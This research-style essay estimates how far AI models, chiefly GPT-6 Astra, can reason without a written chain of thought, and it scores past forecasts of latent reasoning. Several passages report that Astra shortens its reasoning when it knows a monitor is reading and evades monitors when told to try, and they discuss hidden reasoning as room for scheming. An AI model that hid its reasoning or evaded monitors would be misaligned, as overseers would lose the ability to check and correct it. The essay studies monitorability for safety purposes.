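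GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. For comparison, the horizon for software tasks in which models may write out their reasoning had doubled about every 182 days.

They also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to reach a correct answer in eight attempts, instead of by human times. Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could do what took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and this figure doubled every 437 days. The two measures agree fairly well, which is reassuring because many of the human times came from a language model.

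Ward and colleagues thought three minutes of hidden reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a scenario looked like a test, but probably too little for complex long-term scheming. They measured what models could do without writing out their reasoning, and did not claim that models were hiding it.

### Astra's time horizon

OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that UK AISI tested the model on competition maths before its release. UK AISI estimated a 50% horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon rose 8.6-fold in one generation. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would have taken a little over three years.

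UK AISI warned that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If Astra's training data included the test problems or close copies of them, the model could have recalled answers instead of working them out. The institute also had limited time for its tests. However, OpenAI's own tests supported the same conclusion. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number, which left no room to reason in the answer itself. OpenAI does not plan to offer this setting to customers.

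Outside researchers instead tell Astra to answer immediately, then check that the API reports no reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes such a test on 37 of the benchmarks from the earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
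| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder pattern puzzles) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64 | 89 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Writing shell commands | 88 | 87 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. Because the gains were broad, contamination is unlikely to explain all of them. They varied widely, from large improvements in abstract reasoning to small ones in Sudoku and crosswords.

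These scores are hard to turn into a single horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The fitted curve for short-answer tasks was almost flat (k was about 0.28). On that curve, the chance of success falls from 80% on a one-minute task to 50% on a task of two and a half hours. So a small change in the data can move the horizon by hours, and the confidence interval had no upper limit.

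The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the estimate from 150 minutes to 19, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they left out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied, the estimate was 9 minutes. Their overall guess was 15 to 40 minutes, which includes UK AISI's figure.

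The weak point is the assumed scores of zero. One reader objected that nobody knows how Astra would do on new tasks of two to four hours, and that the data would be consistent with a score around 50%. On this view, we can say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. Even 8 minutes is more than the earlier trend predicted for 2028.

These estimates may also be too low, because researchers may not have found the best way to get answers out of the model. For example, adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score on competition maths by another 12 points.

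### Tests on newly written questions

An outside researcher who suspected contamination wrote 24 new prompts and gave each one to Astra and Sol at least 20 times. Most were multi-hop questions, in which each step depends on the answer to the one before. One series describes a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asks which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each version describes the city less directly than the last.

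| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As above, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As above, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. The researcher estimated Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. The results are strong evidence that the improvement is real, because Astra can't have memorised questions that didn't exist when it was trained. But the sample is small, and both models may sometimes have used a shortcut to skip a step.

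A person who knows the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. Astra can solve some maths problems that take people half an hour but still fail at a short chain of trivia, so "30 minutes" is a poor guide to how long it could plan in secret. Planning may be more like the trivia, where each decision depends on the last, than like a maths problem that the model can approach in several ways at once.

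Another outside test measured serial computation more directly. Models were given random lists of instructions such as "b = b − d" and asked only for the final value of one variable. At a 50% success rate, Astra could follow about four times as many instructions as Sol and seven times as many as GPT-4. But Astra could sometimes guess the results of multiplications and divisions from statistical regularities. All the models did worse on new versions built from operations without that weakness, such as swapping two variables, though Astra still led the rest by a factor of about three.

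This test is poor evidence that Astra carries results across tokens in shared stores, even though that could explain how it achieves a sevenfold gain over GPT-4 with at most twice the depth. The model has to do the calculation while reading the prompt, and transformers normally process all the positions in a prompt together, so the late loops of one position can't feed the early loops of the next.

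Extra depth can also increase the number of swaps a model can track more than proportionally. A model can combine 16 swaps in pairs to get 8 rearrangements, then combine those to get 4, 2 and finally 1, which takes four rounds instead of the 16 needed to carry out the swaps one by one. Eight rounds would cover 256 swaps, so doubling the depth could in principle make the list many times longer. A better-trained model might also find such methods where GPT-4 did not. The result shows that Astra is much better at tracking steps, but it is little evidence of how deep Astra is.

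Astra still needs to write out its reasoning on harder problems. For one of its monitoring tests, OpenAI selected maths problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Under ordinary conditions, most of the drop in monitorability came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, or none. Much of the gap with Sol closed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

### What OpenAI attributes to architecture

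In its study of 10 November 2026, OpenAI examined how four parts of a model's development affect monitorability. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. In a typical test of control, a model is told to reason in alternating capital and lowercase letters. In UK AISI's version, Astra followed 93% of such instructions and Sol 48%.

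| Part of development | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Improves reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the chain of thought |
| Training on model-generated data | Can increase control over the chain of thought |

OpenAI called both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reported that the study covered models from GPT-5 to Astra, and that more control over the chain of thought did not always make a model better at evading monitors. It also said that a smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little, and is easier to monitor, but that there is commercial pressure against this because the extra text costs more to generate.

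The November study fits better with OpenAI's earlier denials than it first appears to. In the system card, OpenAI said it was "quite confident" that architectural changes had not caused the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought. The study found that architecture affected reasoning without text, which that statement doesn't cover. Korbak made a broader claim in September, attributing the whole drop in monitorability to greater intelligence. The study does support him on the importance of pretraining.

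OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) also gives figures on how much the company's pretraining has improved. Pachocki reports that the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was in effect choosing among about 2.5 possible next tokens, and recent models among about 2.2. Pachocki says that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76. He expects further progress to make models still harder to audit.

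*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. A sudden improvement in pretraining in 2026 would help explain a sudden jump in Astra, but it is less helpful for the years before. At one doubling every 373 days, no-CoT horizons would have grown about sixfold while OpenAI's perplexity barely changed. Either OpenAI's models fell behind the general trend in those years, or something other than lower perplexity was raising their horizons.

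draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity do more without text, and argued that architectural improvements can add to the effect. Since loops can themselves lower perplexity, a more telling comparison would be between looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity. In Google's small experiments, a looped model was better at reasoning than an ordinary model that predicted text more accurately, so Astra might reason better without text than its perplexity alone would suggest.

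### How much the loops could explain

Some critics find OpenAI's explanation inadequate. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the system card, questions the claim that recurrent depth had little or nothing to do with the loss of monitorability. The researcher behind the multi-hop questions argued that "more intelligent" is not a mechanism, and that something specific must let Astra look up more facts and use them in sequence. Loops are a natural candidate because, if early layers retrieve facts, a second pass gives the model a chance to look up a fact that depends on what the first pass found.

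A rough estimate of the effect can start from a comparison of 35 open-weight models, in which each doubling of the no-CoT horizon went with either 1.3 times as many layers or 4.2 times as many parameters. If Astra were simply Sol with every layer run twice, its estimated gain over Sol would depend on how much a repeated layer helps compared with a new one.

| Assumption | Change in the horizon | Horizon, starting from Sol's 3.6 minutes |
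|---|---|---|
| A repeated layer is as good as a new one | 6.2 times | 22 minutes |
| Two loops are worth 1.38 times as many layers | 2.3 times | 8 minutes |
| Two loops are worth 1.38 times as many parameters | 1.2 times | 4 minutes |

The figure of 1.38 comes from Schwethelm and colleagues' scaling law. UK AISI measured 30.9 minutes, so even the most generous assumption leaves part of the rise unexplained. The first two rows are probably too high, because models with more layers are usually larger in other ways too, and the comparison attributes the whole effect to depth. OpenAI's better methods could make its loops more effective than the published ones. Loops could therefore account for anywhere from a small part of the rise to most of it, and better pretraining very likely accounts for some.

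Another possible explanation, which involves neither loops nor intelligence, is the training data. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* notes that OpenAI did not consider changes in the pretraining text, which may now include many descriptions of laboratories monitoring chains of thought. Such descriptions could help explain why Astra writes less when it knows that a monitor is reading, but not why it can solve harder maths without writing. Astra was generally better than Sol at evading monitors when OpenAI told it to try, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra's successor is better still in some tests.

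The papers are most fairly judged on recurrence, because that is the technique they described. If The Information's report is right, Astra uses it in deployment, and the papers correctly showed that it could work in a language model. The greater danger that safety researchers saw in the papers was a model with vastly more hidden depth, and no publicly known product has that. Astra's ability to reason without text has still grown quickly, and according to OpenAI, much of that growth would have come without recurrence.

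## The time from publication to deployment

Companies have put written chain of thought into products and, if GPT-6 Astra uses it, recurrent depth as well, which would make two of the four main techniques. Outsiders know of no product that uses pause tokens or continuous thoughts. Filler tokens have no lag to measure, because no company had to adopt them. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

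| Technique | Paper | First known deployment | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | Wei and colleagues, January 2022 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 31 |
| Recurrent depth | Geiping and colleagues, February 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (reported) | 19 |
| Continuous thoughts | Hao and colleagues, December 2024 | None | 24 so far |
| Pause tokens | Goyal and colleagues, October 2023 | None | 38 so far |

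These are elapsed months. Counting by calendar month gives 32 for chain of thought instead of 31, because the paper came out at the end of January.

The newest disclosures leave the last two rows unchanged. Two more companies announced models with hidden computation in November 2026, and both models use loops. Willison (2026) quotes the announcements in *GLM-5.4*. On 20 November, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. The company says this lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. The Chinese company Z.ai followed three days later with GLM-5.4, its first looped transformer.

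### Choosing the dates

The lag for recurrent depth depends far more on the choice of first publication than on the choice of product. flyingpenguin traces the idea to 2016, when Alex Graves of DeepMind published a way for recurrent networks to adapt how much computation they do. The Universal Transformer applied this to transformers in 2018, and a 2023 paper by Giannou and others supplied the term "looped transformer". Geiping and colleagues released their model, Huginn, in February 2025, and The Decoder's article *Huginn* described it to a general technology audience that same month.

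The table gives the lag in months for two starting points and three products.

| Starting point | Nanbeige4.2-3B, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Inkling 2 Mini, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Transformer, July 2018 | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| Geiping and colleagues, February 2025 | 17 | 19 | 21 |

Nanbeige4.2-3B is the earliest product whose developer has confirmed using the technique. Astra is more comparable to o1, since both are flagship models from a leading laboratory, but its use of loops has only been reported. The choice between them changes the lag by two months, while counting from 2018 instead of 2025 adds more than six years.

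If the lag is counted from the first public paper on a technique, 2018 is the better starting point, because the Universal Transformer already repeated its layers. 2025 is also defensible, because Geiping and colleagues first showed the idea working in a language model of several billion parameters that year, and The Information compared OpenAI's technique to theirs. Chain of thought also has two possible starting points. OpenAI's o1 came about seven years after the 2017 paper that first solved maths problems through written reasoning. Both techniques were deployed seven or eight years after the early idea, and between one and a half and three years after a paper that resembles the product.

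A forecaster would prefer the shorter count because it gives a usable warning. But someone reading in February 2025 could not have known that Geiping's paper would be the one that resembled a product.

### Why techniques without a product belong in the count

The two completed lags average 25 months. This underestimates the lag for techniques in general, because techniques that take longer to reach deployment are less likely to have been deployed by the time of the count.

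Suppose researchers publish two techniques at the start of every year for six years. Companies always deploy one of the pair after one year and the other after five, so the true average lag is three years. At the end of the sixth year, an observer would find products using all six fast techniques but only two of the slow ones. The average lag of those eight is (6 × 1 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 2 years, which is too low because it leaves out the four slow techniques that haven't been deployed yet.

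The problem is worse in a young field. Most research on latent reasoning in large language models dates from 2024 or later. For a technique published in December 2024, the longest lag that could be observed by December 2026 is 24 months. If the technique takes five years to reach deployment, it won't be among the completed cases by then.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They use a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which keeps every patient in the calculation for as long as the records last. For techniques, it estimates the share still undeployed after t months:

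S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over every month i up to t in which a deployment occurred.

Here dᵢ is the number of techniques deployed at month i after publication, and nᵢ is the number still under observation at that month that had not been deployed earlier. The calculation for the four records in the first table is short enough to do by hand.

| Months after publication | Event | Techniques still under observation | Share still undeployed |
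|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | OpenAI deploys recurrent depth | 4 | 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 24 | The record for continuous thoughts ends | 3 | 0.75 |
| 31 | OpenAI deploys trained chain of thought | 2 | 0.75 × 1/2 = 0.375 |
| 38 | The record for pause tokens ends | 1 | 0.375 |

The median lag is 31 months, the point at which the share of techniques still undeployed falls to half or below. Continuous thoughts count as undeployed for the 24 months observed and then leave the calculation. The method does not require that a company ever adopt them.

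If recurrent depth is dated from the Universal Transformer instead, the first deployment comes at 31 months, when three techniques are still under observation. The estimated share of techniques not yet deployed then falls to 2/3. Pause tokens leave observation at 38 months, so recurrent depth is the only technique left, and the share falls to zero when it is deployed at 98 months. Changing this one starting date more than triples the median, to 98 months.

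A second method gives different answers again. If every undeployed technique has the same chance of deployment each month, the best estimate of that chance is the number of deployments divided by the total months of waiting:

2 / (19 + 24 + 31 + 38) = 2/112, or about 1.8% a month.

The median lag is then about 39 months. With the 2018 start, the monthly chance is 2/191, or about 1.0%, and the median lag is about 66 months. These figures give a 12% to 19% chance that a company deploys continuous thoughts in the next 12 months. Yerram and colleagues found poor results on longer maths problems, which is a reason to lower this estimate, because a constant monthly rate doesn't account for how well a technique works.

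### How little four records can support

The estimate at 31 months is based on only two techniques that had reached that age, one of which a company then deployed. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share still undeployed runs from about 1% to 81%, so the data are compatible with anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the techniques reaching products within 31 months.

Even that interval assumes that the records are correct, and some deployments may be secret. If Google had secretly put pause tokens into a Gemini model 20 months after the first paper, the true share still undeployed would have reached one half at 20 months instead of falling below it at 31. Companies rarely describe the architecture of their best models, so this kind of error is quite possible. It can only make the recorded lags longer than the true ones.

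The choice of cases pushes the estimate in the opposite direction. The list includes chain of thought and recurrent depth because they became important, and continuous thoughts and pause tokens because they are the best known of the techniques that didn't. The surveys of latent reasoning describe dozens of others. If we added 16 of them, each still undeployed after 36 months, the share still undeployed at 31 months would be 19/20 × 17/18, or about 0.90, and there would be no median. A fair estimate would need a list of techniques drawn up before anyone knew whether they would be deployed, with a rule for what counts as the same technique.

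The histories of the four techniques also aren't independent, since the success of o1 probably made companies less interested in pause tokens and more interested in loops.

The publication lag is also a poor measure of how long a company takes to act on a paper. OpenAI had convincing results on trained reasoning well before it released o1, and it may have started work on looped models before Geiping and colleagues published. If so, the 19 months are the time between a university group finishing a public experiment and OpenAI finishing a product, and the paper may not have influenced OpenAI.

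### Whether AI-assisted research shortens the wait

AI systems now help with the coding and experiments that turn an idea into a product, so lags should get shorter. The records seem at first to fit this expectation, since chain of thought took 31 months to reach a leading laboratory's product and recurrent depth took 19.

But that comparison can't distinguish faster development from the effect of counting before slower deployments have happened. Any technique published in February 2025 and deployed by December 2026 must have a lag of 22 months or less, whether or not companies have become faster. With the 2018 start, the lag instead increases from 31 months to 98.

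The speed of imitation doesn't show a clear change either, though it seems a better measure. Inkling 2 Mini came out 78 days after Astra, and GLM-5.4 came out 81 days after. DeepSeek was faster in 2024, when AI tools were much weaker, putting a preview of its reasoning model online 69 days after o1-preview. Both developers may also have been training looped models before the news about Astra broke. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions Loopie, a July 2026 research model with 20 billion parameters that runs its layers twice, so interest in larger looped models was already growing.

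In a 2026 review of their forecasts, members of the AI Futures Project, the group best known for predicting automated research, wrote that they wished they had better estimates of how much AI speeds up research. They had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before a study by the evaluator METR found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. They thought that by late 2025 the real speed-up had reached about the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so these estimates are a poor guide to the speed-up now.

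Even a large speed-up in research would shorten only part of the lag. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in April 2025, a company runs the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Its algorithmic progress becomes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computing power and extra coders bring diminishing returns. Suppose, as a made-up example, that research takes 20 of the 30 months between a paper and a product, and the final training run and safety tests take the other 10. Doubling the speed of research would cut the total by only a third, to 20 months. If AI also helps researchers publish more papers, more techniques will compete for the same few training runs, and the average paper may be less likely to reach a product.

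Changes in how companies use their computing power might explain the timing even without new research. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 essay from the research group Aether, notes that laboratories until recently used about 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for the training that follows it. By the time of xAI's Grok 4, in 2025, the two seemed to be about equal. Feeding vectors back along a text is particularly inefficient in pretraining, so the shift makes recurrent designs more attractive. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives this as one possible reason why looped models arrived when they did. However, the shift explains Astra less well than it would a product based on Coconut, because a looped model can still process all the words of a training text together.

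### What *AI 2027* predicted

The best-known forecast of latent reasoning comes from *AI 2027*. In the scenario, a fictional company, OpenBrain, adds "neuralese recurrence and memory" to its models in March 2027. The passage reproduces a figure from the Coconut paper and describes the same basic method.

*AI 2027* also gave a possible reason why no leading company was known to have done this yet. It suggested that the gain in performance was probably still too small to justify the slower training, in which the model has to compute its vectors one after another, as Coconut does. It forecast that research would reduce the slowdown and increase the gain by April 2027, and in the story this happens with help from thousands of automated researchers.

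AI 2027 places the adoption of latent reasoning in March 2027 but allows for other outcomes. Models might instead learn to think in efficient artificial languages, or to write reasoning that looks harmless to a monitor. The first AIs to automate AI research might also still think in mostly faithful English, which would make the whole story more optimistic. March 2027 was not the authors' median date either. The scenario has an AI matching the best human coders in early 2027. In the authors' model, 2027 was the most likely single year for that milestone, but their own medians ranged from 2028 to 2030.

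Whether Astra fulfills the forecast depends on what counts as neuralese. Under a loose definition, a leading model must run some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Under a strict one, it must be able to reason at length in its vectors, with no text in between.

On the loose reading, and if the report about Astra is right, the timeline in *AI 2027* was too slow. Astra came out six months before OpenBrain's breakthrough. The gap between public releases is ten months, because OpenBrain doesn't sell a version of its new model until July 2027.

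On the strict reading, the forecast isn't due yet, and Astra doesn't fulfil it. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* sets the threshold at 10,000 large operations in a row, such as matrix multiplications, without readable text in between. It counts about five of these per layer. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as in the earlier examples, it performed about 600, and a model twice as deep would perform about 1,200, or about an eighth of the threshold. The essay takes its definition from Fabien Roger, whose own threshold is ten times higher.

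In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, took a position closer to the strict reading. The blog describes the news about Astra as the arrival of a little recurrence, but distinguishes this from a model that loops until it has finished a problem. It argues that companies can't currently train such a model because models learn to reason step by step from human writing, and there is no comparable record of reasoning in vectors.

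*AI 2027*'s prediction came true only loosely, and not in the way the scenario described. The obstacle it identified, having to train one position at a time, applies to Coconut but not to looped layers, so if the reports are right, OpenAI didn't need to solve it to build Astra. Nobody has shown that automated researchers contributed as the scenario predicted.

### Other dated forecasts

On forecasting sites, early bets on very fast adoption lost. Metaculus' *By May 15, 2025, will there be a frontier reasoning model* (2025) asked whether such a model would be publicly known by that date to do much of its reasoning outside natural language. Fourteen forecasters gave this an 18% chance, and it didn't happen. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will top open-weight LLMs in 2025 reason opaquely?* stood at 29% in July 2025. At the end of the year, no model of that kind was at the top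 of the open-weight rankings.

A third question, Manifold's *Will the state-of-the-art AI model use latent space to reason by 2026?*, was based directly on the Coconut paper. Its probability fell from 18% in April 2025 to 3% by December. One trader had replicated Coconut and reported that it saved tokens but wasted computation. Another bought "Yes" after hearing Jack Rae, a technical lead on Google's Gemini 2.5, say on a podcast that latent reasoning shouldn't be taboo. Rae's remark was evidence of interest at Google, but a different laboratory later reportedly used latent reasoning.

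The Metaculus question *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) took the term "neuralese recurrence" from *AI 2027*. In August 2025, the median forecast was 19 June 2027, with a 25% chance of a release before 18 September 2026. Astra came out 15 days before that date, so on the loose reading, forecasters had given slightly less than a 25% chance of a release that early. By November, when 49 people had answered, Metaculus' estimate had moved more than five months later, to 1 December 2027, even though ByteDance published Ouro, the strongest looped model yet, at about that time.

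The forecasters can't have intended the loosest reading, in which any looped model counts. The question is about a model's first release to the public, and Geiping and colleagues had released the weights of their looped model four months before the question opened, so there would have been nothing left to predict.

Manifold had two later markets on leading models, with different rules. In one, *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?*, a trader asked about Geiping and colleagues' paper, and the market's creator ruled in November 2025 that models with recurrent blocks would count, which is the loose reading. In April 2026 traders gave a 39% chance that a state-of-the-art model would qualify by January 2027, 57% by 2028 and 65% by 2029.

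The other market, Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?*, was meant to be stricter. It requires an architecture that lets a vector pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. In December 2025 traders gave this a 22% chance by July 2026, 38% by January 2027 and 50% by July 2027. A model that can only run its layers twice would not qualify, but one whose operator can raise the number of loops at will might, even if customers always get two. OpenAI hasn't said which kind Astra is, so there isn't enough public information to resolve the market.

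The usual measure of such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. If Astra counts, the 38% forecast for January 2027 scores (1 − 0.38)² = 0.38, worse than always answering 50%. If it doesn't count and nothing else qualifies by then, the forecast scores 0.38² = 0.14, which is fairly good. Whether Astra counts affects the score more than any plausible change in the forecast would have. Only seven people had traded in that market, so its prices are closer to a small poll than to a crowd's judgement.

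Longer-term markets tend to have stricter criteria. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* runs to the end of 2030 and resolves "Yes" only if people can't follow the model's thinking. It stood at 70% in February 2026. Astra wouldn't qualify, because it still writes readable reasoning on hard problems.

### The case against early adoption

Shibo Hao, Coconut's first author, told Quanta Magazine that latent reasoning would need more time and research to become mainstream. The passage, quoted in the forum post *Popular science article in Quanta Mag article on "Reasoning in Latent Space"*, explains that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had invested heavily in their existing architectures and were unlikely to rebuild them soon. Hao's prediction has held up well for continuous thoughts but proved too pessimistic for recurrent depth, partly because adding loops to a transformer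 takes much less rebuilding than he had in mind.

Taylor Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, made the clearest dated prediction against neuralese. It forecast that language models would still use a text-based chain of thought at the end of 2027, "not neuralese". Lunt argued that recurrent models are hard to train and expensive to run because their work is difficult to split up. Astra does write a chain of thought, but it fits the "not neuralese" part of the prediction only on the strict reading. Lunt's broader premise was that language models would plateau, and they have not.

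*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gave six reasons to expect the transition and seven to doubt it. One reason for doubt was that researchers had tried for years without finding anything that worked at scale. The essay didn't reach a confident conclusion, but it leaned slightly more towards ordinary transformers than two prediction markets did. One of those markets, created by Roger, gave a 47% chance that the first AIs to transform the economy would reason mainly in text.

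The table scores the main forecasts as of December 2026, taking The Information's report about Astra as correct.

| Forecast | What it predicted | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | March 2027, inside one company | Six months too late | Not due yet |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | June 2027 (median) | Nine months too late | Not due yet |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | December 2027 (median) | Fifteen months too late | Not due yet |
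| Manifold, December 2025 | 38% by January 2027 | Worse than a coin toss | Good so far |
| Manifold, April 2026 | 39% by January 2027 | Worse than a coin toss | Excluded by the market's rules |
| Hao, 2025 | Not soon | Wrong | Right so far |
| Lunt, 2025 | Not by the end of 2027 | Wrong | Right so far |

*AI 2027* and the two Metaculus medians imply lags of about 27, 30 and 36 months from the Coconut paper to deployment. These are close to the 31 months that chain of thought took, so the forecasters' timing was reasonable given the one completed case they had. On the loose reading, much of the error came from the forecasters watching Coconut when a different technique was closer to deployment.

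Forecasters who extrapolated from model capabilities instead of papers on new architectures also expected slower progress. Astra's estimated no-CoT time horizon was years ahead of the trend Ward and colleagues had projected.

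## What missing papers show

Forecasters who followed the papers mostly watched the companies that had published work on latent reasoning, which were Meta, Google and ByteDance. But the first leading laboratory reported to use it was OpenAI, which had published almost nothing on the subject. How much a forecaster can conclude from a lack of papers depends on how likely the laboratory would be to publish its work on the technique if it were doing any.

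### The arithmetic of silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Let "building" mean that a laboratory is developing a technique for a product, and "silence" that it has published no paper on it. Then

P(building | silence) = P(silence | building) × P(building) / P(silence).

Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 laboratories are building looped models, so the starting probability that a given laboratory is building one is 30%. Of the 700 that aren't, 10% publish a paper on loops anyway, out of scientific interest, and the other 630 don't.

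If all the laboratories are secretive, 80% of the 300 builders, or 240, stay silent, along with 630 laboratories that are not builders. A silent laboratory then has a 240 / (240 + 630) chance of being a builder, or about 28%. If the laboratories are all open, only 30% of the builders, or 90, stay silent, and the chance is 90 / (90 + 630), or 12.5%. The same method works for a laboratory that does publish.

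| Type of laboratory | Silent if building | Silent if not building | Chance it is building, after silence | Chance it is building, after a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretive | 80% | 90% | 28% | 46% |
| Open | 30% | 90% | 12.5% | 75% |

A lack of papers is strong evidence against a project only if the laboratory would normally have published. For a secretive laboratory, it lowers the estimate by only two points, because the laboratory would probably have published nothing either way.

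Forecasters often want to know whether any leading laboratory will use a technique, and missing papers are even less informative about that. If each of five laboratories has a 30% chance of building a model that uses the technique, the chance that at least one is doing so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If none of the five has published on it, that chance falls only to 80% when all of them are secretive, but to 49% when all of them are open. These figures assume that the laboratories decide independently, which is unrealistic because they watch each other closely. But the figures show how a forecaster could be right to doubt each company separately and still be surprised when one of them releases a product.

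### How openly the laboratories publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy for research papers, citing seven current and former scientists at the laboratory. The scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary of the report, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Three former DeepMind scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals'. DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests.

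If the embargo applies to work on model architecture, outsiders cannot infer anything about DeepMind's results after early June 2026 from the lack of a paper in early December. A paper that DeepMind began in response to Astra in September could then not appear before March 2027.

DeepMind hasn't stopped publishing on the subject, however. *Mixture-of-Recursions*, which it co-wrote, came out three months after the Financial Times report. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, by three DeepMind researchers (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, April 2026), argues that ordinary transformers are fundamentally limited at tracking a situation that keeps changing, because each new input pushes the model's record of the situation into deeper layers, where the earlier layers can't use it. Recurrence is one natural remedy. The paper shows that people at DeepMind are thinking about the problem, but it is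 much weaker evidence about what Google puts into Gemini.

Later in 2025, Meta began requiring an additional review before FAIR, the laboratory behind Coconut, could publish its research, according to The Information's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*. Some FAIR members saw this as a restriction on their freedom. Meta had been pushing them to contribute to its products and to spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. A Meta spokesperson disputed this account, saying "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". heise online's *FAIR* also included this reply.

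Meta also lost people who might have written further papers. Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025) reports that the October cuts spared TBD Lab, a new group with many highly paid recent hires. Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reports that Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, told colleagues in November that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company.

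Silence from Meta is therefore weaker evidence against a coming product than it was when Coconut came out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Meta was once an open laboratory like the one in the table, so that silence lowered the estimate from 30% to 12.5%. If it would now stay silent 70% of the time when building and 95% of the time when not, silence lowers the estimate only from 30% to 24%. Both rates of silence are higher than before because extra reviews and departures reduce the number of papers whether or not a product is on the way.

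Meta's policy on model weights has moved in the other direction. Its new research unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, produced its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 (Kahn, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, 2026). *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that in August Meta released the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer under an open licence and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. Open weights are better evidence than a paper because anyone can examine the model and the code that runs it to see how many layers it has and whether any repeat.

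Anthropic publishes a lot of safety research but little about how it builds its models. *Behold Mythos!*, a profile of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the number of parameters and the architecture as undisclosed.

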